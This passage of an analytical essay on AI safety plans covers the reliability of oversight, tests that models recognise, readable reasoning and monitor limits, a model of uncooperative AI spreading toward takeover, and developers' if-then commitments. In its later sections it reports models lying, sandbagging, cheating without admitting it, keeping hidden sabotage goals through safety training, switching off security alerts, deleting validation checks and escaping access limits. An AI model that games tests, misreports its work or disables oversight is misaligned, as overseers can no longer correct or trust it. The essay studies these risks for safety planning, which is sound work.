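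The plan leaves much to later judgement. Shah and colleagues postpone work on superintelligence, on models that edit their own weights, and on goals that drift as a model learns during use, because protections are easier to design once people know how a capability arises. If AI turns out to speed up capabilities research much more than safety research, developers will have to decide then how to correct the imbalance. People will stay involved in amplified oversight, but the form of their involvement is an open question, and they may delegate more as they come to trust the AI. Waiting is sensible only if the assumption about sudden jumps is right, and is otherwise dangerous.

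The plan treats AI's ability to learn new skills while in use as a signpost for drifting goals. Shah and colleagues thought this ability was too weak to cause much drift, and cited ARC-AGI, a benchmark designed to be easy for humans and hard for AI. Leading models now score highly on the original version of the benchmark. These scores don't show that a model's goals will drift, but they weaken one reason for postponing the problem.

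Google DeepMind has updated parts of the plan but does not appear to have replaced it. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still call it the best place to read their team's overall vision. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, which puts the misuse part into practice, has changed more. The September 2025 version covered a wider range of risks and described risk management in more detail (Google DeepMind, 2025), and a later version added capability levels for less severe risks. The team has published a separate roadmap for AI control.

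The 2026 summary illustrates Dewar's last three steps well, although Shah and Farquhar do not present it that way. Their team relies heavily on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem, and this helps only while people can follow it. The team's tool for measuring how legible the reasoning is can provide a signpost. Its research on when developers can train on the reasoning without making it much less legible is a shaping action. Its roadmap for AI control is a hedging action, because the team expects to rely on control next if the reasoning becomes unreadable.

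### Dickens's eight conditions

Michael Dickens counts the conditions differently. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, considers Google DeepMind's plan the best he knows of from a leading AI company, but argues that it fails unless all of the following are true:

1. Capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. People have enough time to develop protections after stronger capabilities appear.
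3. Somebody can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities if they exist.
5. Developers can align the AI that they use for alignment research, or can easily spot its misalignment, or do not need it to be aligned.
6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment research.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to humanity's survival.
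8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment in principle.

Dickens calls this a *depth-first* plan, because each step needs its own condition and one failure ruins the plan. He prefers *breadth-first* plans, in which a second action works even if the condition for the first is false, and a third works if both of the others have failed. The broadest published example he gives is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four scenarios. He cautions that he wrote most of the post soon after April 2025 and is unsure where companies' plans now stand. That caveat matters less for Google DeepMind than it may for other companies, because Shah and Farquhar still recommend the same paper.

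Several of the conditions match the paper well. Google DeepMind intends to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test whether models have reached them, although these steps matter most for preventing misuse. The condition about Google's computing power is close to the paper's requirement that safety research accelerate alongside capabilities.

The condition about a predictable pace is less accurate. Shah and colleagues assume no large jumps relative to *inputs*, but they explicitly allow for very fast progress by the calendar. This makes the condition about time more doubtful, because capabilities could rise smoothly with research effort and still leave people very little time to react. The proposed solution is to have AI do more of the safety work, so having enough time depends partly on whether that AI is trustworthy. Dickens lists time and trustworthiness as separate conditions,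 but they would tend to fail together.

Half of Dickens's list concerns *bootstrapping*, in which each aligned AI helps to align its successor. Shah and colleagues discuss this mainly as a way to reach aligned superintelligence, a goal they postpone, and they say the plan does not primarily aim to produce an AI safety researcher. If bootstrapping proved impossible, the plan would lose its route to aligned superintelligence, but monitoring and access restrictions could still protect people from the less capable systems the plan mainly covers. Dickens's claim that any one failure would ruin the whole plan is therefore too strong.

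However, Dickens is too optimistic about the helper AI. He suggests that developers might not need to align it if humans can monitor it through amplified oversight. In the paper, amplified oversight is mainly a way to train an aligned model, and bootstrapping is possible only with an aligned model. Containment may stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but it cannot make the model do its best at alignment research, and people may struggle to detect sabotage in novel research. The three alternatives that Dickens counts under this condition therefore offer less protection than he suggests.

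One commenter on the post doubted that a plan could cover very many futures. The commenter argued that no plan would save people if a model could become vastly superhuman within hours and without warning, and that otherwise people need a chain of AI systems that each reliably align the next. This is a fair objection to a plan whose alternatives all end with aligned superintelligence. It is weaker against halting development, which does not need such a chain. According to Dickens, Barnett and Scher prefer halting.

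### What several routes add

Dickens gives no probabilities, but the earlier invented figures show why he wants more breadth. A route that depends on eight independent conditions, each 90% likely to hold, has a 43% chance of working. If a plan has three such routes that fail independently, and only one needs to work, its chance of working is about 82% (1 − 0.57³).

Now suppose there is a 20% chance of an event that defeats all three routes. If the routes otherwise work as before, the plan's chance of success is 80% of 82%, or 65%. Adding more routes cannot raise it above 80%.

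| Plan | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| One route | 43% |
| Three independent routes | 82% |
| Three routes, 20% chance of a shared failure | 65% |
| Four routes, 20% chance of a shared failure | 72% |
| Three routes, 10% chance of a shared failure | 73% |

In this example, halving the chance of the shared failure helps slightly more than adding a fourth route. The calculation treats 43% as each route's chance of success when the shared failure does not occur. If the 43% already accounted for that failure, three routes would together have a 72% chance of success instead of 65%, so anyone using such estimates needs to know whether they include the shared failure.

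### Looking for shared causes

Planners can look for shared causes by listing, for each route, who does the work, what information and tools those people use, who pays them and who can overrule them. Anything that appears under more than one route is a possible shared cause. Planners can then suppose that it has failed and cross out every route that needs it.

For example, a developer might count three ways of catching a dangerous model: feedback during training, a safety review before release and monitoring afterwards. If the same dozen specialists do all three with help from the same AI assistant, the checks could fail together. A wave of resignations could stop all the work, and a type of deception that the assistant always misses could get through every check.

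Google DeepMind's plan has a weaker form of this problem. It uses amplified oversight both to train the model and to review the most suspicious cases that monitoring finds. If amplified oversight misses a certain kind of misleading argument, training may reward the model for making it, and monitoring may then let it through. Access restrictions are a more independent protection, because they limit what a model can do even if nobody notices that its answers are misleading.

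To guard against failures of this kind, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the people who attack the misuse protections separate from those who build them, to avoid shared blind spots. They also caution against training a model on its monitor's verdicts, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. They say any safety argument based on supervision must allow for AI monitors that are themselves misaligned and deliberately fail to report what they detect.

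Assumption-Based Planning gives little help with conditions that fail together. Eight conditions can fail in 2⁸ − 1, or 255, combinations, and Dewar and colleagues recommend examining each failure separately unless a particular combination clearly matters. This keeps the work manageable but can lead planners to miss shared causes. Dewar and colleagues do note that one event can undermine many assumptions. In 1985, for example, signs that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have cast doubt on assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases, containment and the future of NATO. Planners can therefore list events and check which conditions each would break, which takes only 80 checks for ten events and eight conditions.

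### How the list goes wrong

The most dangerous omissions are often assumptions that seem too obvious to write down. According to RAND's description of Dewar's 2002 book, many unwelcome surprises come from assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. This is more likely when a plan works, because its assumptions gradually become part of the organisation's habits. Other assumptions are awkward to mention, such as the Army plan's assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. An AI developer might similarly assume that its future leaders will want to carry out its safety plan. Dewar suggests listing all the load-bearing assumptions the planners can think of and showing the list to outsiders, since people enjoy pointing out an obvious omission.

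A plan can also create new conditions. In Dewar's example, a company responds to a cheaper competitor by modernising its factory, and then depends on timely equipment deliveries and stable interest rates. Similarly, a developer that adds an AI monitor depends on the monitor being honest. Planners should therefore go through the list again after choosing their shaping and hedging actions.

Counting conditions can be misleading because the count depends on how finely someone divides them. "The overseers respond in time" is one condition, but it could also be three: they see the alarm, understand it, and act. If someone gives the single condition a 90% chance of holding, then splits it and gives each part 90% as though they were independent, the chance falls to 73% although the plan hasn't changed. Dickens says in a footnote that the real aim is to maximize the chance that all of a path's conditions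 hold together, and that having fewer conditions is only a rough guide to this.

Long lists cause trouble too, because nobody can monitor or prepare for everything on them. Dewar and colleagues at RAND suggest ranking assumptions by risk, which they define roughly as importance multiplied by the probability of failure. Under deep uncertainty nobody can agree on that probability, so planners may only be able to sort the conditions into rough groups. Dewar and colleagues also advise against shortening the list too early, and say that leaders should approve any cuts. They note that planners might once have crossed off the disappearance of the threat to Western Europe as too unlikely, but it then happened.

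## Will people still be able to oversee the systems?

Any plan that leaves work for later depends on people still being able to oversee the systems then. This condition is easier to check when split into four parts. Overseers need accurate information about what a system is doing, the ability to understand that information, time to act on it, and a working way to correct the system.

Each ability can fail while the others hold. Suppose a developer's *agent*, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, copies customer data to the wrong place. If the log omits the copying, the overseers have no true signal. If the log records it among 40,000 lines that nobody can follow, they lack understanding. They might also understand the log a day too late, or understand it in time but have no authority to stop the agent.

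The four abilities work in sequence, so the chance of correcting a failure is the product of their individual chances. If each works 90% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, overseers correct 0.9⁴, or 66%, of failures. That is just below the 67% needed to break even in the earlier hypothetical project, which had an equal chance of gaining 10 and losing 30. If the chance of a true signal drops to 70%, overseers correct only 51% of failures. Even if the other three abilities were perfect, they would correct only 70%, so planners usually gain most by improving the weakest ability.

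### The properties that present oversight relies on

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, of whether oversight will last. The researchers interviewed 25 experts from leading developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They define oversight as detecting undesired behaviour or properties, whether by auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use or investigating an incident afterwards. Their evidence is therefore mostly about whether overseers will get a signal and understand it, and less about whether they will have the time and means to correct the problem.

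Present oversight relies on properties that today's AI systems happen to have and later ones may lack. The best example is the readable chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that prompting models to think out loud makes them more capable and moves more of the relevant computation into ordinary language. Developers did not adopt this practice to give overseers a record, and they would have a commercial reason to drop it if another way of reasoning worked better.

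Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined five sources of signal.

| Source of signal | Property it relies on | How the property could fail | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Harmful actions are obvious, and models have limited ability to game tests | Tasks become harder for people to follow, and models recognise more tests | Tests that resemble real use, and better methods of AI control |
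| Chain of thought | Models do complex reasoning in readable text | Training makes the text less informative, or new designs hide the reasoning | Text-based designs, and no training on the text that monitors read |
| Internal activations and circuits | People can interpret the concepts inside a model | The concepts change during training | Measurements of the change, and more mature tools |
| Memory | Systems store memories and exchange messages in text | Systems store memories in unreadable formats or keep updating their weights | Text-based memory, and logs good enough to reproduce an incident |
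| Honesty training | Honesty learned in training carries over to real use | Models are honest only in training | More research on how far the training generalises |

In a LessWrong summary of their paper, Jordan Taylor and his colleagues describe a model's chain of thought as currently the most informative signal for monitoring, but one under significant pressure. Watching only the model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight for tasks in which a harmful action is plainly incriminating. Tools that examine a model's internals are a promising backstop. Developers have started to use the simplest ones in some products, but the more advanced ones are not ready for broad use where safety is critical.

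The full study identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and rates them for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem will reach its stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The highest severity rating means the problem would substantially compromise a source of signal and leave no clear fallback. The ratings are judgements and don't cover systems far more capable than people.

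With many pathways, oversight can be likely to degrade even if each pathway is unlikely to occur. If 20 independent pathways each had a 10% chance of occurring (invented figures), the chance of at least one occurring would be 88%. As with a plan's conditions, shared causes would lower that chance but make several sources degrade together. The AISI researchers therefore recommend research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail for the same reasons.

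The finding is about what will happen without effective intervention. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute's own account of the study, describes existing techniques as largely working well on today's systems. Taylor personally thinks people can usually catch current models that deliberately do bad things. Models unaware of their own bad trait are usually much harder to catch, so a model's honesty about itself would not be enough to reveal it.

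UK AISI also warns that nobody routinely tracks many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing. Planners would then have no signpost to show that one of their most important conditions was failing. Taylor and his colleagues recommend that developers state which properties their safety claims rely on, measure them and forecast whether they will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire".

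### What the experts disagree about

Some interviewees expect designs that reason entirely in hidden internal states to replace those that reason in text, and others do not. If this happens, people will lose one of the strongest sources of oversight. Any plan that works only if people can read the reasoning assumes, explicitly or not, that it won't happen.

The experts also disagree about whether developers can prevent harm by watching a model's actions and blocking, reversing or regenerating suspicious ones. If this works, a developer could safely use a model whose goals it doesn't fully trust; otherwise, before release, it needs stronger evidence that the model is aligned.

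But the experts dispute that kind of evidence too. They disagree about how much can be learned from *honeypots*, which are controlled scenarios designed to reveal whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance. This affects how much weight a release decision can place on current alignment tests. The experts also disagree about whether a model trained to be honest or to reason transparently will stay that way in real use. Both doubts arise because these methods could give false reassurance if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested or trained.

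### Tests that models recognise

Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which is called *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company measures alignment through fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on that page, OpenAI finds that models get better at recognising tests with each generation. Test environments that seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next. A developer therefore can't assume that a test it validated last year still measures the same thing.

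A 2025 study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research suggests that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to follow a written specification against scheming, then measured covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately underperforming, in more than 180 test environments (The Decoder, 2025, *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*). The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the other. However, covert actions increased when the researchers removed mentions of being tested from the models' reasoning, and decreased when they added such mentions. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested.

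A later study, published in November 2026 by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, found the opposite. It compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of the company's coding tool. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0–83.7% of test cases, the models wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

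Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that recognising the test mattered less than what the models thought it was measuring. Overall, 46.1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate was 61.3% when the model correctly guessed that it should respect the warnings, but 22.8% when it guessed that it should resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, which called for the opposite response.

Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample. Even so, the two studies together suggest that test recognition can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. A developer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the gap varied by 27 points even among these six similar results.

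Researchers may also be undercounting how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without writing that it has. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which the AI developer Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its measures of this are imperfect. The report also discusses models that deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. This would be a serious problem for if-then commitments, because a model that hides a capability may never trigger them.

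A partial solution is to make tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release by simulating its use. Models identified conversations as tests about as often in the simulations as in real traffic, and more often in traditional tests. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation gave more accurate estimates than the previous model's record in 8 of 11 comparisons, and than a set of challenging prompts in all 4. These results are encouraging, but the comparisons were few. According to Infobae, OpenAI's December page adds that models can detect even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent.

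Outsiders have begun to check the tests as well. On 13 November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which the research organisation's staff would work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Outside assessors might find weaknesses that a test's designers missed, but this project lets them assess the tests only once, and the tests may become outdated with the next model.

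### How long the reasoning will stay readable

Reading a model's reasoning could show overseers what the model intends as well as what it does. The main reason to expect this to work, given by Delaney, Guest and Araujo in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, is that AI systems, like people, have to think in steps to solve complex problems. If the model writes out those steps, a monitor can find a concerning intention and stop the model before it acts.

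The argument is weaker for problems that a model can solve without writing anything down. More capable models may be able to do more this way, so Taylor and colleagues recommend measuring how much a model can work out in a single pass through its network. It also matters whether developers trained the model to reason at length before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that when a model without this training writes out its reasoning at a user's request, the text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other answer. Reasoning models have this training, so the text can be part of how they reach the answer.

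Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI have tried to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines three types of test, based on interventions, on the process a model follows, and on properties of the outcome, and proposes a common measure of *monitorability*. It reports that reading the reasoning of today's models has been effective at detecting misbehaviour, but warns that this may not remain so with different training methods, different data or larger models. Like Google DeepMind's tool for measuring legibility, this measure could serve as a signpost.

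UK AISI has tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. Overseers who rely only on a model's reasoning and its answers to questions would therefore miss some of the cheating, so they also need evidence of what the model did.

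### Understanding the signal in time

People have to supervise more work as agents become more independent. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks an agent to do and what the agent does. The user sets a goal, but the agent decides how to pursue it and carries out its plan through tools and connected systems. Overseers can miss harm done along the way if they check only the final result, but checking every step may take them nearly as long as doing the task themselves.

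This strains both understanding and time, because a person can usually understand more by taking longer. Manheim and Homewood discuss critics who object to describing human control simply by how autonomous a machine is. Such descriptions can neglect whether the supervisor has lost track of the situation, whether the context has changed, and how far the supervisor trusts the machine. These problems can affect even a conscientious supervisor with full authority to intervene, so requiring a human to approve each decision doesn't ensure that anyone will understand the decision.

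AI monitors can do much of the reading for people. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* describes a system OpenAI announced in March 2026 to monitor its internal coding agents. An AI model reads each agent's full record, including its reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and sends only the problematic cases to people. The system covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

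Reviewing a session soon after it ends is fast enough for damage that people can undo, such as a bad change to a program under test, but too late to prevent an irreversible act during the session. The system monitors most traffic, but the sessions it misses come mainly from unusual or local set-ups. That coverage is reassuring only if the missed sessions are no more dangerous than the rest.

People must also review the cases that the monitor flags. Suppose agents run 100,000 sessions a day and 100 of them contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. Reviewers then receive 1,089 cases a day, of which only 8% are real. At ten minutes a case, this would occupy 23 people full time. If agent use grew tenfold, the developer would need 227 reviewers or a better monitor. The developer could reduce false alarms by making the monitor less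 sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more real cases.

These figures are invented, but they show why a plan should specify how many cases people will receive, how long each will take and who will review them. With a competent and honest AI monitor, the need for human reviewers can grow more slowly than the number of sessions.

### Whether corrections work

Even if overseers notice and understand a failure in time, they still need a correction that works. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training greatly reduced covert actions in tests, as The Decoder reported. But in a separate experiment, the researchers first gave a model a hidden goal of sabotage, and later safety training suppressed the goal without fully removing it. In another, they trained a model for safety and then for performance alone, and deceptive actions increased again. Overseers may therefore have to check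 corrections after every later round of training.

Simpler corrections, such as blocking an action or switching off an agent, don't depend on changing what a model has learned, but they can fail for more ordinary reasons. Infobae describes a case OpenAI had disclosed, in which an agent turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on the workplace chat service Slack. The agent had no need of hostile intent to remove a signal that overseers relied on, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. OpenAI's audits also found models that removed validation checks that blocked their tasks. Developers can reduce this risk by preventing agents from changing the alarms and checks that apply to them.

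### The case that oversight can keep up

The evidence on test recognition and readable reasoning shows that particular oversight methods are weakening, but developers can replace or protect them. More capable systems can also help people oversee other systems. Developers have advantages over the systems they oversee, because they can examine a model's internals, run the same situation many times and control which tools the model can use. They can also choose designs that are easier to oversee, if they are willing to accept any loss of performance.

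Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers exclude the most informative and fragile sources of information from training, so that they can serve as independent checks, and make sure these sources wouldn't fail for the same reasons as the ones used in training. They also recommend that developers favor text for reasoning and memory, keep detailed logs, and use varied monitoring and auditing methods. Existing techniques could probably have prevented some past oversight failures, which suggests that part of the problem is neglect rather than a lack of methods.

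This is a strong case that developers could preserve a good deal of oversight for a while. It is weaker evidence that they will, because choosing readable designs may mean giving up performance that competitors keep. The study also finds that emerging methods are not yet mature enough to compensate for the expected erosion of oversight. The argument that AI will help is incomplete without an explanation of why AI helpers will improve oversight faster than the systems become harder to oversee.

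### EleutherAI's model of the race

The non-profit research group EleutherAI has built a mathematical model of this race. It divides the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI into two pools. *Cooperative* work tends to produce successors that are easier to oversee and correct, and *uncooperative* work tends to produce harder ones. Each pool leads to more of the same kind of work, so an early advantage can persist. The model treats uncooperativeness as a share of tasks, because a system may cooperate on most tasks but not all.

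Four main quantities determine the result:

- *Leakage* is the share of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative behaviour in successors.
- *Relative reproduction* is how well uncooperative work spreads compared with cooperative work.
- *Coverage* is the share of misbehaviour that developers' monitors and audits can detect.
- *Repair speed* is how quickly developers fix the problems they have detected.

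Leakage goes only one way, since EleutherAI assumes that careless work seldom makes a system more cooperative. Coverage declines if new kinds of failure appear faster than monitoring improves. Some of the decline comes from uncooperative work that makes misbehaviour harder to detect, but some would happen anyway because larger, faster and more automated systems are harder to observe. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, the list of possible developments grew faster than the planners' responses.

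A simplified version of EleutherAI's equations shows how the quantities interact. Suppose AI does almost all the work, both pools reproduce equally well, and each repair turns uncooperative work into cooperative work. Let U and C be the uncooperative and cooperative shares, k the leakage rate and f the share of misbehaviour that developers have fixed. The uncooperative share of the next generation is whatever has leaked or survived, less what developers have fixed:

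U = (1 − f) × (kC + U)

Rearranging gives

U / C = k × (1 − f) / f

In the long run, f equals coverage (the share of misbehaviour that developers detect) multiplied by ρ / (1 + ρ), where ρ is repair speed. At EleutherAI's central value for ρ, 1.27, developers have fixed only about 56% of the problems they know about at any time, because new ones keep arriving. If they detect half of all misbehaviour, f is therefore 28%. With an invented leakage rate of 10%, uncooperative work settles at about 20% of the total. Doubling repair speed lowers this to 15%, about as much as raising coverage from 50% to 64% would. Halving leakage instead lowers it to 11%. A developer that detects many problems but fixes them slowly therefore gets much less benefit from its monitoring.

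The full model starts with 5% of AI labour uncooperative, and on EleutherAI's central estimates the share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. The share would end just below 10% if leakage were half the central estimate, if uncooperative work spread about 30% less effectively than cooperative work, or if detection and repair were three to six times more effective. The outcome would move towards a takeover by uncooperative AI if leakage were higher, if uncooperative systems found very effective ways to grow, or if avoiding detection proved much easier than detecting misbehaviour. Leakage and how effectively uncooperative systems grow matter more than detection.

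Better monitoring is not enough on its own. In this model, detection and repair would have to improve greatly to have the same effect as halving leakage. This favours making systems reliable from the start over counting on people to catch their failures.

In EleutherAI's model, people don't hand over control at any single moment. AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year in its simulations, and nothing special happens then. Among simulated cases in which the uncooperative share ends above 20%, the median case crosses that level when AI labour is about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after overtaking it if growth continues at the assumed rate. The fastest quarter cross within about five months of AI overtaking human labour, while the slowest quarter take more than three years. An annual review might be frequent enough in the slow cases but useless in the fast ones.

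The numbers are much less certain than the equations make them look. EleutherAI estimated several important quantities from weak proxies and says better evidence could easily overturn them. The model assumes all observed misbehaviour can spread to successors, which isn't true today. If only a fraction ever does, the uncooperative share stays small, but if some kinds spread much better than others, the danger could be greater than the central estimate suggests. The model also holds leakage constant, assumes corrections never hit cooperative work by mistake, and ignores that control measures can limit undetected harm. It is least reliable once the uncooperative share is large, so the 25% result is better read as a sign of trouble than as a forecast.

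In the model, observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, even though uncooperative work hides some of it. But for every simulated path that ends well, there is one that looks almost the same and ends badly, so a low rate of observed misbehaviour can't show that a developer is safe. EleutherAI recommends keeping old models, old audits and records of how people used the models. Developers could then apply new audits to old models and estimate, with a delay, how much the original audits missed. EleutherAI found some support in Anthropic's published model documentation for the prediction that newer audits reveal more misbehaviour in the same model.

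The model also holds safety policy and spending constant. In its simulations, developers never respond to rising misbehaviour by slowing down, spending more on repairs or stopping use of an AI model.

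## Will promised responses be carried out?

Developers sometimes slow down or stop, and several have promised to do so if their models reach certain capabilities. These if-then commitments are simple contingent plans. Since 2025, some models have come close enough to the triggers to allow a comparison between what developers promised and what they did.

### How the commitments work

Holden Karnofsky set out the format in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In one of his examples, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers have no easy way to get that help. A commitment of this kind needs a capability that triggers it, a test that can detect that capability, and a safeguard good enough for the developer to carry on. People can sign without agreeing on when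 the capability will arrive, or whether it ever will, which is an advantage under deep uncertainty.

Anthropic had published a policy of this type a year earlier, in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. For a model that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, Anthropic promised stronger security against theft and stronger protections before release. It also promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and at least every three months, so that it would notice when one passed a threshold. If capabilities outran the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped the policy would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding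 regulation, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

Two competitors, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed with similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below them. The commitments were voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds.

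In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared companies' existing commitments to the first version of a software product. They were often vague and came with little justification, but a company could try them, notice what went wrong and improve them. Waiting for mature research on AI risk instead could easily take decades. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

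Letting companies revise their commitments is sensible when nobody yet knows how to measure the triggers. But a company that is free to improve a commitment is also free to abandon it, and counting revisions doesn't distinguish between the two. It helps to ask whether the company had learned something about the danger or had found that keeping the promise had become more expensive.

### Promises and conduct compared

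| Trigger | Promised response | Actual response |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude model might substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction | Stronger security and safeguards before release | Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 |
| Anthropic's safeguards fall behind its models' capabilities | Pause training | In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead |
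| An OpenAI model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI paused some work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and began releasing a restricted version in September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | None published | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run |
| An OpenAI agent gets round limits on internet access | None published | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
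| GPT-6.1 Astra strays outside its authorised scope in tests | None published | OpenAI shelved the planned October release |
| Claude models breach three outside organisations | None published | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training |
| No incident, but Anthropic wants better security and alignment | None published | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

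The release of Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a kept promise. Anthropic applied the stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. Keeping the promise also required fairly little sacrifice, because the company could start selling the model as soon as the protections were ready.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

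A company gives up much more by keeping a promise to stop training. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite built around roadmaps for safety work and regular reports on risk. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

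The argument for the change is that one company's pause doesn't stop anyone else. If a rival is close behind, the dangerous capability arrives at about the same time anyway, and the more cautious company has less say over how others handle it. Amodei has defended the company's general strategy in similar terms, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei added that a company has more power to pull others towards better safety practices if it is in the lead.

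Anthropic had delayed a release unilaterally before it had any such policy. In the summer of 2022, it finished training the first Claude and decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway. According to TIME, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but "not totally clear-cut".

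Critics doubt that the benefits of staying in the lead outweigh the harms. The newsletter Transformer covered version 3.0 under the title *The end of voluntary pauses*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race for safety standards also draws other companies into a faster race for superintelligence. If the standards are still far too low, as thezvi believes, this is a bad trade. Amodei accepts that a company can improve others' practices without being in the lead, though with less influence.

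The new exception is also very wide. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, the policy would seldom require a pause. And the pledge lapses when a rival is close, which is when the temptation to skimp on safeguards is strongest. Competition could make several of a plan's conditions fail together, and the company has written it into the plan as a reason not to respond.

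The revision still has some merit. A company that would break an unconditional pledge at its first serious test does not help outsiders by leaving it in print, and Anthropic at least announced the exception before relying on it. But Anthropic made the change because of its competitors' position, not because it had found the danger to be smaller than it thought.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

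OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and to protect the model during development as well as after release.

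On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first Critical model for cyber capability. OpenAI began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

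This is roughly how Karnofsky meant the format to work. OpenAI noticed that a model might have reached a threshold, tightened its controls before it was sure and before any release, and then released a restricted version. However, the whole process took only 27 days from the first announcement, and OpenAI defined the threshold, chose the safeguards and decided when they were good enough, all while it had a valuable product waiting for release. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had responded but had much less evidence about whether the response was sufficient.

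Developers kept the promises that let them continue once they had added protections, but not the one that could have required a company to stop while others went ahead. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but anyone judging a plan could reasonably trust the first kind of promise more. They should also check whether the required protections exist yet, because if nobody knows how to build them, keeping the promise would mean stopping.

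### Pauses that nobody had promised

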